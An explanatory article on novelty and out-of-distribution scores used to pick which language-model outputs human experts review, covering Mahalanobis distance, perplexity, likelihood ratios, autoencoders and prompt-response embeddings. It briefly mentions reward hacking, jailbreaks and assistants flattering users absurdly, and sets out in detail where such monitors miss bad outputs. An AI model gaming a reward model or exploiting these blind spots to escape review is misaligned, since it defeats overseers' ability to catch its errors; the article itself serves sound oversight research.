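# Novelty and out-of-distribution scores for choosing which model outputs people review

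## What novelty scores are for and the argument behind them

A novelty score measures how different a piece of text is from a chosen collection of texts. One use is deciding which of a language model's outputs a human expert should read. The technique comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a field of machine learning that tries to spot items from a different source, or distribution, than the data a model learned from. Some items differ from that data more than others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) treat articles from other news publishers as near-OOD and transcripts of dialogue as far-OOD for a summariser that learned from BBC news articles.

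Suppose a language model writes 10,000 outputs in a week, and the experts who can judge them have time for 200. Some method has to pick those 200, and the other 9,800 go out unread. The review budget is the number of outputs that experts can check in a given period. The yield is the share of checked outputs that turn out to be wrong or harmful, so 30 bad outputs among the 200 make a yield of 15 per cent. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, instead measure the fraction of all wrong answers that nobody reviewed.

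Some fields are already short of qualified reviewers. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Few people can judge such translations, and newly translated texts have no human translation for comparison. The stakes are higher with AI agents that run code and act on their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists human review as one possible response when monitoring detects concerning behaviour.

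### The models and the measurements

The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model that people are training or whose outputs they review. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. People cannot judge everything a policy writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use its scores in place of human judgements for the remaining outputs.

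Those judgements usually take the form of preference data: a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and that is the one the person preferred. In the standard model, the chance that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

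$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives a little over 99 per cent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. Developers then train the policy to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward through flaws in the reward model rather than through better outputs.

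An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent a text, which lets a computer compare texts numerically. Liu and colleagues describe how a reward model turns the embedding of a prompt and response together into a single score. In a model such as LLaMA 7B, this embedding has 4,096 entries. Ren and colleagues get an embedding of an output by averaging the model's internal vectors for each token (a word or part of a word). Most novelty scores in use measure how far a new embedding lies from the embeddings of known texts.

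The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. In OOD research the positives are items from a different source, but a team with a review queue wants to find wrong or harmful outputs. A detector could in principle reach 0.95 on the first task and 0.5 on the second.

### Novel compared with what

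An output is novel only relative to a reference set of other outputs or text, so its score depends on which set is used. For language models, there are at least three candidates: the outputs experts have already reviewed, the outputs the reward model trained on, and the text the policy trained on.

A customer-service assistant might write a short database query to delete duplicate customer records. The query scores low for novelty against the policy's training text, which contains a vast number of such queries. It gets a middling score against the reward model's training data, which is mostly comparisons of prose answers, with some code in other programming languages. It scores near the maximum against the outputs experts have reviewed, which include no database queries because customers only began asking for them this week.

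The three scores also change at different rates. Once an expert has read a query, similar queries become less novel relative to the reviewed set, but the other two scores don't change. The reward model's training set stays fixed until someone retrains the model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model learns from the outputs of an early policy and then scores outputs from a policy that moves further from that early version as training continues. Outputs can therefore become more and more novel relative to the reward model's training set.

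One also has to specify which text is scored. Metzger's novelty index scores the Pali passage against the Pali corpus. It rises when a passage has rare words and few close neighbours, and falls when the passage repeats stock formulas. It can be computed before any model translates the passage, and it gives all three translations of a passage the same score. Ren and colleagues compute separate scores for the input and the output, which makes sense because an ordinary input can produce a strange output.

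### Three things that resemble novelty

Low confidence is the property most easily confused with novelty. Suppose the assistant answers a question about delivery dates, the most common question it gets, and the policy's probability is split almost evenly between Tuesday and Wednesday. The answer has low confidence and low novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where both are high. A classifier's training to tell cats from dogs did not require it to learn what an airplane is, so it may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane happens to have whatever features separate the two animals.

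Disagreement between judges, whether people or models, is also distinct from novelty. Reviewers may have read hundreds of curt refusals of borderline requests and still be evenly split on whether a particular one was right. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reserves the term "true ambiguity" for cases where more than one answer is possible regardless of any model's output, and familiarity doesn't remove that ambiguity. Some researchers train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues object that such models agree more as the data grow. With unlimited data they would agree everywhere, even on items from other sources, so their disagreement would not flag those items as unfamiliar.

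Rarity is also different from novelty. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), which notes that researchers use such terms inconsistently, illustrates the difference with a Falabella, a very small breed of horse, and a zebra. The Falabella is an unusual horse, while the zebra is not a horse. In a review queue, the equivalent of the Falabella might be a refund letter in Welsh. The assistant writes one in every 10,000 outputs, but the experts have made sure to read all of them, so the next one is rare without being novel. Conversely, after an update, a third of all outputs might open with a phrase that no reviewed output contains, which would make them both novel and common.

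### Finding bad outputs and teaching the reward model

Experts may read outputs to catch the bad ones now, or to produce labels that improve the reward model later. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, call the first kind of task active search. Success is the number of targets found, so with one check left the best choice is the item most likely to be a target. Gathering labels to improve a model is called active learning. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, compare the two with the same pool and budget and note that they favour different selection rules. An obvious rule for search is to pick the items most likely to be positive, whereas a common rule for learning is to pick those the model is least certain about. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*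 (2021), a survey, describes a similar split in the older literature, where anomaly detection treats odd items as errors or fraud and novelty detection treats them as something to learn from.

The same score can serve the first purpose and fail the second. Suppose an output is almost certainly harmful and the reward model already scores it 5 points below a decent alternative. Catching it is worth an expert's time, but labelling it adds almost nothing to training, because by the formula above the reward model already assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the correct preference. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) argues that the best comparisons for training balance exploring new parts of the embedding space with keeping the reward difference between the two responses moderate.

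In theory, novelty scores are better suited to choosing training data for the reward model than to catching bad outputs. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a method for choosing which pairs of responses people should compare, favours pairs unlike those already annotated, on the reasoning that the reward estimate is least reliable there. However, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows mathematically that collecting preference data closer to the policy's current outputs can reduce the reward model's mismatch. A bizarre output that the policy never repeats is far from the labelled data, but labelling it teaches the reward model about a region that the policy hardly visits. An expert should still see that output if it is dangerous.

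Finding bad outputs and training a reward model also require different kinds of labels. A reviewer looking for bad outputs judges each one individually, while a standard reward model learns from comparisons. A label marking an output as wrong becomes preference data only when someone compares that output with a second response.

The two purposes overlap when some outputs are similar to each other. Garnett and colleagues give a small example with three outputs and time for two checks. Two of the outputs are near copies, so either both are bad or both are fine, and the chance that they are bad is 30 per cent. The third is unrelated and has a 40 per cent chance of being bad. Checking the unrelated output first and then one of the copies finds 0.7 bad outputs on average. Starting with a copy finds 0.88, because if it is bad, the second check can go to the other copy, which must also be bad, and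 if it is fine, there is still time to check the unrelated output. So an unfamiliar output with many similar ones in the pool can be worth checking before one that is more likely to be bad, even for a team that only wants to catch errors.

### The argument in four premises

The case for sending the most novel outputs to the experts goes like this:

1. Detectors can recognise unfamiliar outputs.
2. Unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong or harmful than familiar ones.
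3. Reward models make more errors on unfamiliar outputs.
4. Reviewing unfamiliar outputs beats other uses of the same review budget.

The meaning of "unfamiliar" tends to change between the claims in this list because they call for different reference sets. The claim that unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong is most plausible when the reference set is the policy's own training data. The claim about reward models depends on the reward model's training data. A team deciding what to read next will want to compare outputs with what it has already read. As the database query showed, evidence based on one reference set does not automatically apply to a queue that uses another.

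The argument for detection is that a model's embeddings place similar texts near one another, so an output far from all the known embeddings probably came from a different source. Li and colleagues dispute the premise. They argue that a model keeps the features its training rewarded, and if those features do not distinguish familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, the embeddings overlap and no distance measure can separate them.

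Ren and colleagues give two reasons to expect unfamiliar outputs to be worse: a language model writes one token at a time, so an early mistake affects everything after it, and free text can go wrong in many more ways than a choice among a few labels. But novelty is not defined in terms of quality, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats detecting wrong predictions on familiar data as a separate task. A novelty score will miss wrong or harmful outputs that closely resemble the reference set (familiar errors), and it will take up experts' time with outputs that are unlike the reference set but have nothing wrong with them (harmless novelties). *Designing Data* (2023) acknowledges a similar limit in its own measure of familiarity, which cannot tell noisy data from out-of-distribution data and often needs a person to work out what an unfamiliar item means.

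The premise about reward models has the clearest mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that people give feedback on one distribution of responses and training then produces another. The harder developers optimise the policy, the more often it may reach styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the feedback, where the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that has learned something general about good answers may still score a new format accurately. When it errs, overrating is more worrying than underrating, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well.

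The last premise compares novelty with other ways of choosing outputs, and it could be false even if the other three are true. The simplest alternative is a random sample of 200, which also shows roughly how many of the 10,000 outputs are bad. Another is a selection method in *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which gives a language model a batch of answers, a cost for each and a total budget, and instructs it to pick the answers most likely to contain an error. Park and colleagues would rank answers by the estimated chance of error multiplied by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, divided by the cost of checking. A team can also use more than one rule. Metzger tests novelty, disagreement between translations and a language-model judge's scores as separate signals for the same queue, and novelty might be useful there without being the best of them.

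## How novelty is measured: density, distance and reconstruction error

Density scores estimate how probable an output is under a statistical model of the reference set. Distance scores measure how far the output's embedding is from the reference embeddings. Reconstruction scores come from a network trained to compress and rebuild the reference set, and they rise when the network rebuilds a new output badly. These families overlap. For example, Mahalanobis distance is both a distance score and a density score.

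### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose each embedding had two entries instead of thousands, so that each output was a point on a page. The reference outputs have a mean of (0,0), a horizontal variance of 4 and a vertical variance of 0.25. A new output A at (3,0) is twice as far from the mean as a new output B at (0,1.5). But A is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is not unusual, whereas B is 3 standard deviations away, and very few reference outputs are that far out.

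Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. The first step is to embed every reference output. The second is to compute the mean $\mu$ of the embeddings and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction. A new embedding $x$ then gets the score

$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

This is the squared distance, which is the form Ren and colleagues use. Taking the square root would not change the ranking. When the entries vary independently, as they do here, the formula divides each squared coordinate by its variance and adds up the results. A scores 9/4 = 2.25 and B scores 2.25/0.25 = 9.

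*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software framework that implements many such scores, lists the method as needing little compute and memory but requiring access to the training data. The method also needs a lot of data. For embeddings with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values, and it has no inverse if there are fewer reference outputs than entries. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for their summariser. A team that had reviewed only 500 outputs would have to shorten the embeddings or add a small constant to each variance.

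The formula's typical failure is that it counts every direction, including those unrelated to what makes an output foreign. Li and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the foreign images to find those directions, and directions that improved detection on one foreign dataset worsened it on others. Scaling by variance does not always help either. As they moved from the estimated covariances towards ordinary distance, detection improved at every step, although the fit to the reference data got worse.

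### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Some directions vary a lot in text of every kind, so a large deviation along them says little about whether an output is foreign to the reference set in particular. Ren and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the distance to a broad background set, which has its own mean and covariance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{ref}}(x) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{bg}}(x)$$

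For the summariser, the reference outputs were human-written summaries of BBC articles. The background outputs were the model's own summaries of general web pages, so nobody had to write summaries of those pages. Ren and colleagues add that the model's summaries of unfamiliar pages may be worse than usual, which would make the two sets of outputs easier to tell apart. They treat a positive score as a sign that an output is unfamiliar and a negative score as a sign that it is familiar.

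In the two-dimensional example, let the background also have its mean at (0,0), with a variance of 4 in both directions. The table adds a third output, C, far to the right.

| Output | Ordinary distance | Squared distance to reference | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3,0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| B (0,1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 0.56 | 8.44 |
| C (20,0) | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

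The subtraction works as intended for A and B. Background text varies from left to right as much as reference text does, so A's deviation cancels, while B's remains. But C gets the same relative score as A despite being 10 standard deviations from the reference mean. Relative distance can therefore miss an output that is equally unlike the reference set and the background. C does have a high plain distance, and a team can check both scores without extra computation because the plain distance is already one of the two terms in the subtraction.

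The score also depends on the choice of background text. Ren and colleagues tried two large web collections for their translation model and got the same ranking of test datasets from each. This suggests that the choice between broad web collections may matter little, but a narrow background could give a different ranking.

### A classifier for reference and background text

Anyone with a reference set and a background set can skip the Gaussians and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the embeddings and used its logit (the log odds that a text comes from the background) as the novelty score. Training is fast, and scoring a new output takes one multiplication per entry of its embedding.

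They also show how closely this is related to relative Mahalanobis distance. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions and have the same number of examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{background} \mid x)}{P(\text{reference} \mid x)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(x) + \text{constant}$$

If the two covariance matrices are also equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, which is the form that logistic regression assumes. Relative distance keeps a separate covariance for each set, so it can use differences in spread as well as in the mean. In the example above, both sets have their mean at (0,0) and differ only in spread, so no straight boundary is useful and logistic regression gives A, B and C the same score.

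A classifier also learns only the difference between the reference set and the particular background data it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in "anything else", because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines than to cups and skyscrapers. Similarly, a classifier trained to separate old assistant replies from web text may not flag a new kind of reply for review if it looks more like the old replies.

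### Clusters and nearest neighbours

Real outputs fall into groups, such as refund letters and database queries, and a single Gaussian describes groups badly. Suppose half the reference outputs lie evenly over a disc of radius 1 around (-5,0) and the other half over a similar disc around (5,0). The overall mean is (0,0), where there are no outputs. The variance is 25.25 horizontally, nearly all of it due to the gap between the groups, and 0.25 vertically. A new output at (0,0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible. An output at the centre of either group scores 25/25.25, or 0.99, so the formula ranks an ordinary refund letter as more novel than an output unlike any in the reference set. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a similar example in one dimension, where the fitted Gaussian has its peak at a value highly atypical of the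 data.

One remedy is to fit a mean for each group and use the distance to the nearest mean. *Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) detection*, from the documentation of the Fortuna software library, describes two versions, one with a single covariance matrix for all groups and one with a separate Gaussian for each. If the variance within each group is 0.25 in every direction, the empty midpoint now scores 25/0.25 = 100. But these methods were designed for classifiers, whose training data have class labels. Free text has no such labels, so a team would first have to cluster the text and decide how many groups there are.

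Nearest-neighbour distance avoids that decision. The procedure is to store every reference embedding, compute the distance from a new embedding $x$ to each of them, sort the distances, and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference embedding. The midpoint is at least 4 units from every reference output, so it scores at least 4 whatever $k$ is. An output at the centre of a group scores at most 1 as long as $k$ is no more than half the reference set. In practice people usually scale all embeddings to the same length first, and Ren and colleagues did so because earlier work had found it critical.

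The method needs more storage and computation as the reference set grows. With 10,000 reference outputs of 4,096 entries each, it stores about 41 million numbers and goes through all of them for each new output. That is trivial for a queue of 10,000 outputs a week, but a reference set of billions of training texts would require a sample or an approximate search.

The results depend heavily on $k$. Ren and colleagues took $k = 1{,}000$ from earlier work on image classifiers and point out that finding a better value would need separate validation data. Suppose experts have read 400 refund letters in Welsh. With $k = 1{,}000$, the next one still looks novel because its thousandth-nearest neighbour is some other kind of output. With $k = 1$, a single reviewed letter makes the next one look familiar, even if the reviewer learned very little from reading the first. When the reference set is what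 experts have already read, choosing $k$ in effect means deciding how many similar outputs they should read before moving on.

### Perplexity

The policy is itself a density model. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ of an output written in response to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

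If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. The policy already computes these probabilities as it writes, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It also requires no stored reference set, since the reference is implicitly whatever the policy trained on. Measuring novelty against reviewed outputs this way would require another language model trained on those outputs.

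Perplexity rises with low confidence as well as with novelty. A less obvious weakness is that it can be low for unfamiliar material. Ren and colleagues' summariser had lower perplexity on unfamiliar articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles. A common mistake on the CNN articles was writing "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

### Why a good density model can prefer foreign data

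In the best-known demonstration, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each value in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model could encode a house number in about 3,300 fewer bits, on average, than a new photograph of the kind it had trained on.

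PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time much as a language model predicts a text one token at a time, had the same problem as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs than to house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

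A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen even when the model is perfect. Suppose the reference data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is that same curve. The foreign data have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25, so they lie closer to the peak. The average log density is −1.42 for the reference data and −1.04 for the foreign data. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that house numbers "sit inside" the photographs in this way, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. When they pulled pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, the likelihood of both collections rose. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but the greying experiment supports it.

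*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) puts the point more generally. For any dataset $q$ and model $p$, the average log likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q)$$

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model matches the dataset. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the dataset is, regardless of the model. In the example, the mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood of the foreign data by 0.32 and entropy lowers it by 0.73. The reference data have no mismatch, but entropy lowers their average by 1.42. Foreign data can therefore score higher than the reference data simply because they are less varied. The same applies to text, so a stock phrase that a policy often repeats can have low perplexity however inappropriate it is.

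Another explanation concerns the shape of high-dimensional distributions. In a Gaussian with $d$ dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. With 3,072 dimensions that is about 55 standard deviations. An input at the peak is extremely likely by density and yet the model would practically never produce it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose a test that flags inputs for being too likely as well as too unlikely. For a single input the score is

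$$\left| -\log p(x) - \hat{H} \right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. For a batch, the first term becomes the batch average. They set the threshold by drawing repeated samples from held-out familiar data. A team could apply the idea to perplexity and flag an output that repeats one sentence 20 times. The test has a blind spot where foreign data happen to have ordinary likelihoods, and its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one type of model to another.

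Researchers disagree about whether errors in the model cause these failures. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also point out that data can have high density without being typical, and argue that a failed likelihood test does not prove that the model is badly calibrated. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question the typicality account and attribute the failures to errors in the model's estimates. The bell-curve example supports the first view, because even a perfect model assigns higher density to the foreign data there. But the foreign data in that example are values that the reference distribution also produces. A collection of animals and vehicles contains essentially no house numbers, so their true density should be close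 to zero, and a model that assigns them a high density is wrong.

Two papers suggest why a density model can assign high likelihood to images unlike its training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flow models such as Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar across many kinds of images. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trace part of the problem to the single-peaked Gaussian that such models usually start from. Replacing it with a mixture distribution that has several peaks lowered the likelihood of out-of-distribution images on two pairs of datasets.

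Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can make this mistake and still be good overall. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have very high density and almost no probability if it is thin enough. They illustrate this with two Gaussians in three dimensions, one shaped like a flat sheet and the other like a thin thread. If the sheet holds 99 per cent of the probability and the thread holds 1 per cent, and both are 0.001 units thick where they are thin and 1 unit wide where they are wide, the density at the centre of the thread is about 10 times that at the centre of the sheet. Simple images are like the thread because they vary in fewer ways. They propose treating an input as familiar only if it has a high likelihood and lies in a region where the model's distribution extends in many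 directions.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model is not enough to identify anomalies reliably, because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, if a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has a density of 1. If we record its square instead, an item originally at 0.1 has a density of 5 and one originally at 0.9 has a density of about 0.56, although the items themselves have not changed. A suitable choice of coordinates can give any point any density. The argument applies to densities over embeddings, which are continuous, but not directly to perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities of discrete tokens.

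### Likelihood ratios

A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The likelihood-ratio score compares a model of the reference set with a model of background data:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{bg}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Repetition, plain wording and anything else that makes an item easy to predict in general raise both terms, so their effects largely cancel. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea using Gaussians fitted to embeddings. For text, the simplest version would score each output with two language models, one trained on the reference set and one on general text.

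Li and colleagues use probability theory to argue for the ratio. The goal is to estimate the probability that an item is foreign given what it looks like, and by Bayes' rule that depends on how likely the item is among both foreign and familiar items. A model of the reference set estimates only how likely it is among familiar items. In their example, the familiar data have a mean of 0, the foreign data have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. A model with its mean at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly. It is still a worse detector than a model with its mean far below 0, which fits the familiar data very badly but always ranks larger values as more foreign.

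The background set is only a guess at the distribution of foreign outputs, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such guess is unavoidable, because no method is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which foreign data matter.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle. One half, the encoder, compresses an input $x$ into a short code, and the other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the code. After training on the reference set, the novelty score is the squared error of the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$:

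$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Reconstruction-error methods assume that the network learns to compress only data like its training data. Training takes more compute than fitting a Gaussian, but scoring takes a single pass and doesn't require storing the reference set.

An autoencoder's characteristic failure is to reconstruct inputs well even when they are unlike its training data. The simplest example is a linear autoencoder whose code is a single number. On the first two-dimensional example, it learns to keep the horizontal coordinate, which varies most, and discard the vertical one. B then has an error of 2.25 and A has an error of 0. A point at (300,0) also has an error of 0, because the network can reconstruct any point along the horizontal direction and has not learned the range that the reference outputs occupy. On the two clusters, it reconstructs the empty midpoint perfectly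 too. Larger autoencoders can reconstruct inputs along a curved surface, but they may still learn general-purpose compression that works on inputs unlike the reference outputs. A wider code makes this worse, and in the extreme case the network just copies its input.

Reconstruction error has one advantage for reviewers, which is that it can show them where in an input the problem lies. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used it to find the part of a scan that had caused a liver-outlining model to fail. A single distance for the whole image cannot do this, but distance scores can do nearly the same for text. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score, which in one news article picked out tweets pasted into the text.

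### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns the usual design around. Its code is much longer than its input, but training pushes most entries of the code to zero, so that each input activates only a few. Researchers use these networks to break a language model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, turned one into a novelty score. If $x$ is the model's internal vector for a token, $z$ is the sparse code and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, the score is

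$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

$s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activate feature $i$. The first term is ordinary reconstruction error. The second rises when rare features are active. A feature that appears in 1 per cent of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.

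One test of the score used a small language model trained only on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes. Adding typos to half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. Modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. With typos in a fifth of the words, the score separated clean from misspelt text with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. The two scores were almost uncorrelated on that text, so they seem to detect different things when the change is slight. With typos in 80 per cent of the words, both separated clean from misspelt text almost perfectly.

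These results are for inputs to a toy model, and they do not show how much of the improvement comes from reconstruction error and how much from the rare features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* scores an image without using reconstruction error, by comparing its sparse codes with the average codes for the class the classifier predicts. The method flags the image if they are too dissimilar.

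The work required depends on whether a suitable sparse autoencoder already exists. Suresh and colleagues used one for Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, with 65,536 features, which implies more than 500 million weights. It was trained on a dataset of a million chat conversations, so that dataset is the reference set for any score it produces. A team that wanted to measure novelty relative to its own reviewed outputs could recompute $s$ and the $p_i$ on those outputs, but the features would still come from the chat data.

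### Random network distillation

Random network distillation comes from reinforcement learning, where it rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It uses two networks. The first, the target $f$, has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed vector. The second, the predictor $g$, trains on the reference set to reproduce the target's vectors. The novelty score is the predictor's error:

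$$s(x) = \lVert g(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The predictor should have low error on inputs like those it was trained on and high error on others. The target always gives the same vector for the same input, so the predictor has a single right answer to learn. Ambiguity about what the policy should have written therefore does not itself raise the score. Both networks can be small and take embeddings as input. The method also suits a growing reference set, since a team can train the predictor a little more on each batch of reviewed outputs.

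Prediction error fails as a novelty score when the predictor generalises too well. If the predictor and target networks are both linear and the reference embeddings vary in every direction, the predictor can match the target exactly. The error is then zero for every possible output, including one at (300,0). Nonlinear networks usually avoid this extreme, but how quickly their error grows away from the reference set depends on their design and on how long the predictor trains. If the predictor trains too briefly, the error is large on familiar outputs as well.

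## Which representation of an output defines novelty

Distance scores compare representations of texts, usually embeddings, so if a representation $\phi$ turns two outputs $y$ and $y'$ into the same vector, every score $s$ gives them the same number:

$$\phi(y) = \phi(y') \;\Rightarrow\; s(\phi(y)) = s(\phi(y'))$$

The choice of representation determines what counts as new. As Li and colleagues argued, no formula can recover a difference that the representation has dropped. If the representation keeps a difference but makes it tiny compared with the ordinary variation in the reference set, the score barely changes.

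A fluent proof with one false step is a hard test for all the options. Suppose the reference set contains hundreds of correct proofs that $\sqrt{2}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{5}$ are irrational, all following the same pattern. The proof for $\sqrt{3}$ assumes that $\sqrt{3} = a/b$ in lowest terms, so $a^2 = 3b^2$. Then $a^2$ is divisible by 3, so $a$ is divisible by 3. It follows that $b$ is too, which contradicts the assumption. A user then asks about $\sqrt{8}$, and the policy writes that $a^2$ is divisible by 8, so $a$ is divisible by 8. That inference is false, because 16 is divisible by 8 and 4 is not. The other steps follow, and the conclusion is true. A correct proof would say that $a$ is divisible by 4, which breaks the pattern, so the false proof may resemble the reference set more closely than a correct one would.

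### Prompt, response or both

A score based on the prompt alone cannot distinguish the correct proof from the false one, since both answer the same request. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects seven sets of conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. Four have unfamiliar prompts, such as jailbreaks, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. A prompt score could not detect the other three, because their prompts come from the same distribution as the training data and only the responses are unusual, for example because they flatter the user absurdly.

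A score based only on the response can miss a response that is ordinary in itself but doesn't fit the prompt. "Your refund is on its way" is an ordinary reply to a refund request but a strange reply to a question about opening hours. To detect the mismatch, a score has to represent the prompt and the response together, including how they vary together. Suppose the prompt and response embeddings are each a single number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the score ignores the correlation, the pairs (1,1) and (1,−1) both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. With the correlation included, the distance is 1.05 for the matching pair (1,1) and 20 for the mismatched pair (1,−1).

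The detector in *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) embeds the prompt and the response with Llama 3 and joins the two vectors. It then estimates only the variance of each entry and the covariance between matching entries of the prompt and response vectors. A version with the full covariance matrix had far too many values to estimate and failed completely. The response usually shows which meaning of an ambiguous prompt applies. One of the paper's motivating examples is the question "How can I kill a child", which may be about violence or about stopping a child process in an operating system.

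On AdvBench, a set of requests for illegal or unethical help padded with junk text, PROOD, which embeds the prompt and response together, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.934. COOD, which embeds only the prompt, reached 0.871. The two methods also use different scoring rules, but COOD's rule reached 0.922 in a separate comparison of ways to classify prompt–response pairs. This suggests that most of the improvement came from including the response. PROOD classifies a new pair by whether it resembles 200 examples that fit a label such as "harmful or illegal" or 200 that do not, all written by a language model. Because this is not a pure novelty score, the results are only indirect evidence for using joint embeddings to measure distance from a reference set.

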